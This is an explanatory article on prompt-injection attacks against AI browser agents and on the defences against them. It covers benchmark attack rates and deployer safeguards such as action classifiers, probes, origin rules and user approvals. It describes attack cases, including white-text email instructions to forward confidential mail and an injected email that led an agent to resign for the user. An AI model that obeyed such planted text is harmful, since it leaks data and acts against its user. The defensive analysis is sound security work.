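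|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to developers, which may include extra safeguards. If anything, this favours the other models. The attacks are fixed, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model resists an attacker who adapts to it.

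Gray Swan later expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose to 4.8 percent, and Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0 percent. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2 percent, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where attackers succeeded 4.1 percent of the time within 15 tries, compared with 0.3 percent in coding.

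The 0.19 percent rate for Opus 4.8 also came from a Gray Swan contest. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, and each could score only once per scenario and model. According to Anthropic, 6.66 percent of attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.08 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These rates are useful for ranking the models, but they are a poor measure of the danger from a skilled attacker, because all of a contestant's failures count but a working attack counts only once.

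Academic tests distinguish between starting to follow planted instructions and completing the attacker's goal, a difference that a single rate conceals. In *WASP* (2025), Evtimov and colleagues tested web agents on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, where the attacker could only post as an ordinary user. Agents began to follow the planted instructions in up to 86 percent of cases but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17 percent. Many failed because they weren't capable enough to finish. The researchers called this "security by incompetence", and the protection it gives disappears as agents improve.

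*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap with computer-use agents. It connected a virtual desktop to imitation websites, so an injection on a web page could lead to damage on the computer. Across 864 test cases, agents attempted the attacker's task up to 92.5 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed it in 42.9 percent of cases and OpenAI's Operator in 7.6 percent. In those runs, the agent started on the page with the injection. When agents had to navigate to that page themselves, Claude Opus 4 still completed the attacker's task 48 percent of the time.

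These models and their scores are long out of date, but the distinction between obeying an injection and completing the attack still applies to any new figure. If a developer counts only completed attacks, a low rate may mean that the agent recognised the injection, or that it obeyed but failed to finish the attack.

### What rate is low enough

Willison called the 11.2 percent attack success rate in Anthropic's pilot "catastrophic". He was judging it as a security engineer, for whom a defence that fails one time in nine is inadequate because the attacker will try again. When Anthropic had reduced the rate to 1.4 percent in November 2025, it wrote that even 1 percent "still represents meaningful risk". By August 2026 it was confident enough in its results to offer the extension on every paid plan and let Claude act without approval for each step. Anthropic still calls prompt injection "a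 moving target". According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

Much of this disagreement is about how often an agent will meet a capable attack. An agent that compares prices on ordinary shopping sites may almost never meet one, so a 1 percent success rate is a small risk. Any criminal can email a company's finance department, so an agent working there will certainly be attacked, and the rate matters a great deal. The damage matters too, but a deleted mailbox counts the same as a trivial nuisance in a success rate. Anthropic checked the successful attacks behind Fable 5's 0.3 percent success rate by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

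An average of 0.3 percent could also mean either that every attack works three times in a thousand or that three attacks in a thousand work every time. The second is much worse, because an attacker who finds one of those three can use it on everybody. The results for Opus 5 without safeguards were closer to the second. In 118 of the 129 scenarios, all ten attempts failed, while in the other 11, roughly four attempts in ten succeeded.

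## Which safeguards to put around an agent, and what each one stops

In Anthropic's vendor email example, the user asks only for draft replies, but the email contains an instruction in white text to forward confidential messages. A deployer can try to stop the forwarding in six places, from the choice of accounts the agent can reach to limits that a program enforces whatever the model decides. All six safeguards assume that the browser itself is secure, since malicious extensions can misdirect agents, as Ofonagoro reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (2026).

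### Limit what the agent can reach

A browser profile keeps its own cookies, so an agent working in a new profile isn't signed in to anything. Anthropic recommends a separate profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Atlas has a "logged out mode" which, according to Fortune (2025), lets ChatGPT act without the user's credentials.

An organisation can also limit the agent to a list of approved sites. Administrators on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can set one, and Anthropic recommends a restrictive list for anyone handling sensitive data. In organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, the extension is off by default. After an owner turns it on, it still can't open any site until the owner allows some.

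The maker may also block whole categories of sites. In the 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. It still blocks adult and pirated content, but Claude now asks the user's permission before opening a financial site. A company that relied on the old block would need to add its bank to its own blocklist.

A hijacked agent can't use a login that its browser doesn't hold, however persuasive the injection is. In a logged-out profile, an injection in a vendor email does no harm because the agent never opens the mailbox, but the agent can't draft replies either. Limiting logins and sites doesn't protect the accounts the agent is allowed to use, and an approved site can still display a stranger's text. A password manager can reduce the exposure a little. 1Password's Claude integration fills in the login itself, so the model never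 receives the password, but the agent can still misuse the account once it is signed in.

### Use a model trained against injections

Once the agent can read the mailbox, much depends on how the model responds to the white text. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web content with injections planted in it, and rewards the model when it identifies the planted instruction and refuses to follow it, even if the instruction looks official or urgent. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

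The injections come from a library that Anthropic builds from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and update the safeguards around them.

OpenAI has automated more of the search for new attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to attack the browser agent. This model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again. One attack it found was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.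 OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users.

Training barely inconveniences the user. But developers can train only on attacks that someone has found, and the findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that a newly worded attack is more likely to succeed. A current model will probably ignore the vendor email, because white text with a blunt order to forward confidential mail is an old trick. An attacker could rewrite the order as a routine compliance rule from the user's employer. If the model accepts the rewritten order, the remaining safeguards have to stop the attack.

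### Screen incoming content with probes

A probe scans whatever a tool returns, such as the text of an email, for signs of an injection. When Anthropic's probes detect one, they add a warning to treat the content with suspicion and stick to what the user asked for. Claude may then check with the user. The probes don't delete the suspicious text or stop the agent, so the warning helps only if the model follows it.

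In Google Chrome, a classifier checks each page for injections while the main model is working, and it can block actions based on content it has identified as an attack (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

Blocking is riskier than warning because detectors raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on imitations of five kinds of page, including Reddit threads and Google Forms, and on real, clean pages of the same kinds. WebSentinel missed at most 1 percent of the pages with injections but flagged between 6 and 44 percent of the clean ones. BrowseSafe missed 41 to 64 percent of the injections and still flagged 7 to 39 percent of the clean pages. None of the five did well at both catching injections and leaving clean pages alone. The test did not include Anthropic's or Google's detectors.

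When injections are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate flags mostly clean pages. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages in every million. At that frequency, a detector that wrongly flagged 6 percent of clean pages would raise around 60,000 false alarms for every eight real injections. An agent that stopped for every alarm would be useless, which is a good reason to use a warning instead.

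A probe has a fair chance of catching the vendor email, since honest emails rarely contain hidden instructions to an AI. Without a probe, the model has to notice those instructions itself. Probes are much less useful against false information, such as a fake review or a wrong price, which can lead an agent to a bad purchase without containing any instruction to detect.

### Check each action against the request

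An action classifier ignores the question of whether a page is hostile and checks what the agent is about to do. Anthropic first built its version for Claude Code, its programming tool, and now uses the same mechanism in Chrome. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command or sending data to a website.
2. A separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read.
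3. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking.
4. If the answer is to block, the model reasons through the case again more carefully.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

Keeping what the agent reads hidden from the classifier matters most, because injected text that misleads the agent then can't mislead the classifier too. If a vendor email tells the agent to forward confidential mail to an outside address, the classifier should block the action because the user only asked for draft replies. It doesn't need to see the email to do this.

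In Anthropic's tests on coding tasks, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. When it missed a real case, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

According to the browser version's safety guide, the automated check in Chrome can see the latest screenshot. An attacker might therefore influence the check with an instruction in plain view on the page, though white text on a white page wouldn't appear in the screenshot. Google's equivalent, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. This makes it harder to manipulate but gives it less information for judging unclear cases.

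Neither check helps much when the user's request is vague. OpenAI advises against prompts like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. Forwarding a few messages might look like part of that request. The same problem arises when the attacker's aim fits the task, such as when a planted review steers a shopping agent towards the wrong product.

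### Ask the user before risky steps

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic relied heavily on users to decide which sites Claude could use and to confirm steps such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Willison (2025) objected that users couldn't reasonably be expected to make good decisions about these risks. By August 2026, Anthropic largely agreed when it came to routine approvals, and let Claude proceed with browser actions that its classifier labeled safe. In October it announced that this would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

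Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

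This is strong evidence that constant approval requests make a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence for removing the human check from a browser. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They were also reading computer commands, which are harder to understand than a browser request such as "Forward 14 messages to an address outside your company?" Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents can work longer without interruption. It had conceded earlier that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

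People seem to pay more attention when there is more to decide. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. A deployer can therefore ask users to approve the plan and a few serious steps, and leave the rest to the classifier. Chrome's agent works roughly this way. It asks before opening any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, signing in with a saved password, buying something, or sending a message. Showing users everything the agent reads is less promising. Trail of Bits warns that users may accept long documents without reading them, which it calls "security theater".

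Anthropic's rules leave a gap in the vendor email example. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires the user's permission for some actions in every mode, including changing permission settings and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. It forbids others, such as making purchases and permanently deleting emails. Forwarding an email is on neither list. Claude isn't supposed to follow instructions found in emails, but that rule doesn't help if the model mistakes the instruction for the user's. In automatic mode, Claude could therefore forward the messages without asking the user if the model, the probe and the classifier all fail. The guide suggests supervising Claude closely, or switching to manual approval, when it sends messages in the user's name.

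### Enforce limits outside the model

Unlike the safeguards from training to the action classifier, a fixed limit in the browser doesn't depend on a model's judgement. An injection can make the agent request a forbidden action, but it can't change the browser's record of where a page came from or the rule the browser applies to that page.

In the strictest version, which Trail of Bits recommends, the agent runs in an isolated browser that can't use the user's cookies, history or stored data. Users can then sign in to the accounts a task requires, as with Cowork's browser, though this adds work.

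Trail of Bits also proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would list every site whose content had entered the conversation. With no site on the list, the agent could contact any address. With one site, it could contact only that site. With two or more, it couldn't send any requests, because nobody could tell which site had influenced the model. This would stop a hostile page from sending mailbox contents to an attacker, but also stop an agent from comparing two airlines and booking the cheaper flight.

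Wang and colleagues built a more flexible version, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent summarises or combines texts, the result inherits the labels of the texts it came from.
3. When the agent is about to write something into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin.
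4. If any label differs, the browser stops and asks the user.

Without SOPGuard, handwritten attacks on BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data in 3 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the pair of sites. With it, no leaks occurred in the benchmark. The browser completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2 to 6 percent longer.

SOPGuard still depends partly on the model. When text has changed since the agent read it, SOPGuard relies on the model to identify which sources the new text came from, and an attacker could try to make the model get this wrong. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks, and even those refined by repeated trials raised the leak rate only slightly.

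Google's design for Chrome sorts sites into those the agent may read and those where it may also click and type. A separate check, which hostile pages can't influence directly, decides which sites are relevant to the task. For example, an agent could read ingredients on a recipe site and fill a basket at a grocer. The browser also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an invented address could carry stolen data. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome early in 2026, its agent could still read frames from other sites.

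None of these origin rules would stop the vendor email. The agent reads it in the user's webmail and forwards the confidential messages from the same webmail, so no data moves between sites in the browser. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, demonstrated the problem with a direct message on an imitation social network that told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard allowed this in all 25 runs. It also asked for approval in every run of a harmless task that checked a discount on one site against prices on another.

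Their alternative, SPIDES, labels individual parts of a page. The website marks which text comes from outsiders and which is private, and SPIDES hides both kinds from the agent at first. Once the agent asks to see an outsider's text, it needs the user's approval to click or submit anything on a site where the user may have an account. In most of their attacks, the researchers assumed the worst and replaced the agent's actions with the attacker's as soon as the agent saw planted instructions. SPIDES still blocked every attack. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed 86 percent of harmless tasks, compared with about 91 percent without a defence.

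Those results depend on websites labelling their content correctly, which ordinary sites don't yet do for this purpose. A company could more easily use this approach on internal sites it controls. The results also assume a user who never approves a bad request. Successful tasks needed 1.84 approvals on average, and the cost of running the model roughly doubled.

| Limit | Copying information between sites | The vendor email |
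|---|---|---|
| Separate browser with no logins | Public information only | Stopped, because the agent can't open the mailbox |
| Trail of Bits' origin rule | Blocked | Not stopped |
| SOPGuard | Needs the user's approval | Not stopped |
| Chrome's site limits | Allowed if both sites suit the task | Not stopped by the limits alone |
| SPIDES | Often allowed without approval | Stopped unless the user approves |

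A narrower tool may be the most practical safeguard for email. Trail of Bits suggests replacing an agent's general powers with separate tools for each service, such as one for Gmail. A mail tool could let the agent read messages and save drafts but give it no way to send or forward anything. The vendor email would then fail even if it fooled the model, and the user would still get the replies they asked for. But somebody has to build a tool for each service, and the agent can't handle a site that has none.

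### OpenAI's warning and Anthropic's case for release

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people. It said that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult, and it expected attackers to keep adapting. It aimed to find new attacks before criminals did and make them harder to carry out.

Anthropic released Claude in Chrome to all paying customers in August 2026, although it had called the problem "far from" solved a month earlier. It credited its improved training, probes and action classifier for the release.

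The two positions are compatible. OpenAI predicted that new attacks will keep appearing, while Anthropic argued that current ones fail often enough for a general release. OpenAI had already released Atlas when it made its prediction, and Anthropic still tells users that the risk is "not zero".

Anthropic's promotion of the extension is hard to reconcile with its safety advice. Its release announcement promotes the extension for internal dashboards, older business systems and vendor portals. Its safety guide strongly advises against using it with work accounts that hold sensitive company data, or for financial, legal or medical matters, and says that users remain responsible for whatever Claude sends or buys. Many internal dashboards contain sensitive company data, so a company that follows the guide has to give up much of the advertised use. If it ignores the guide, it is relying on the safeguards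 in accounts where Anthropic advises against using the extension.
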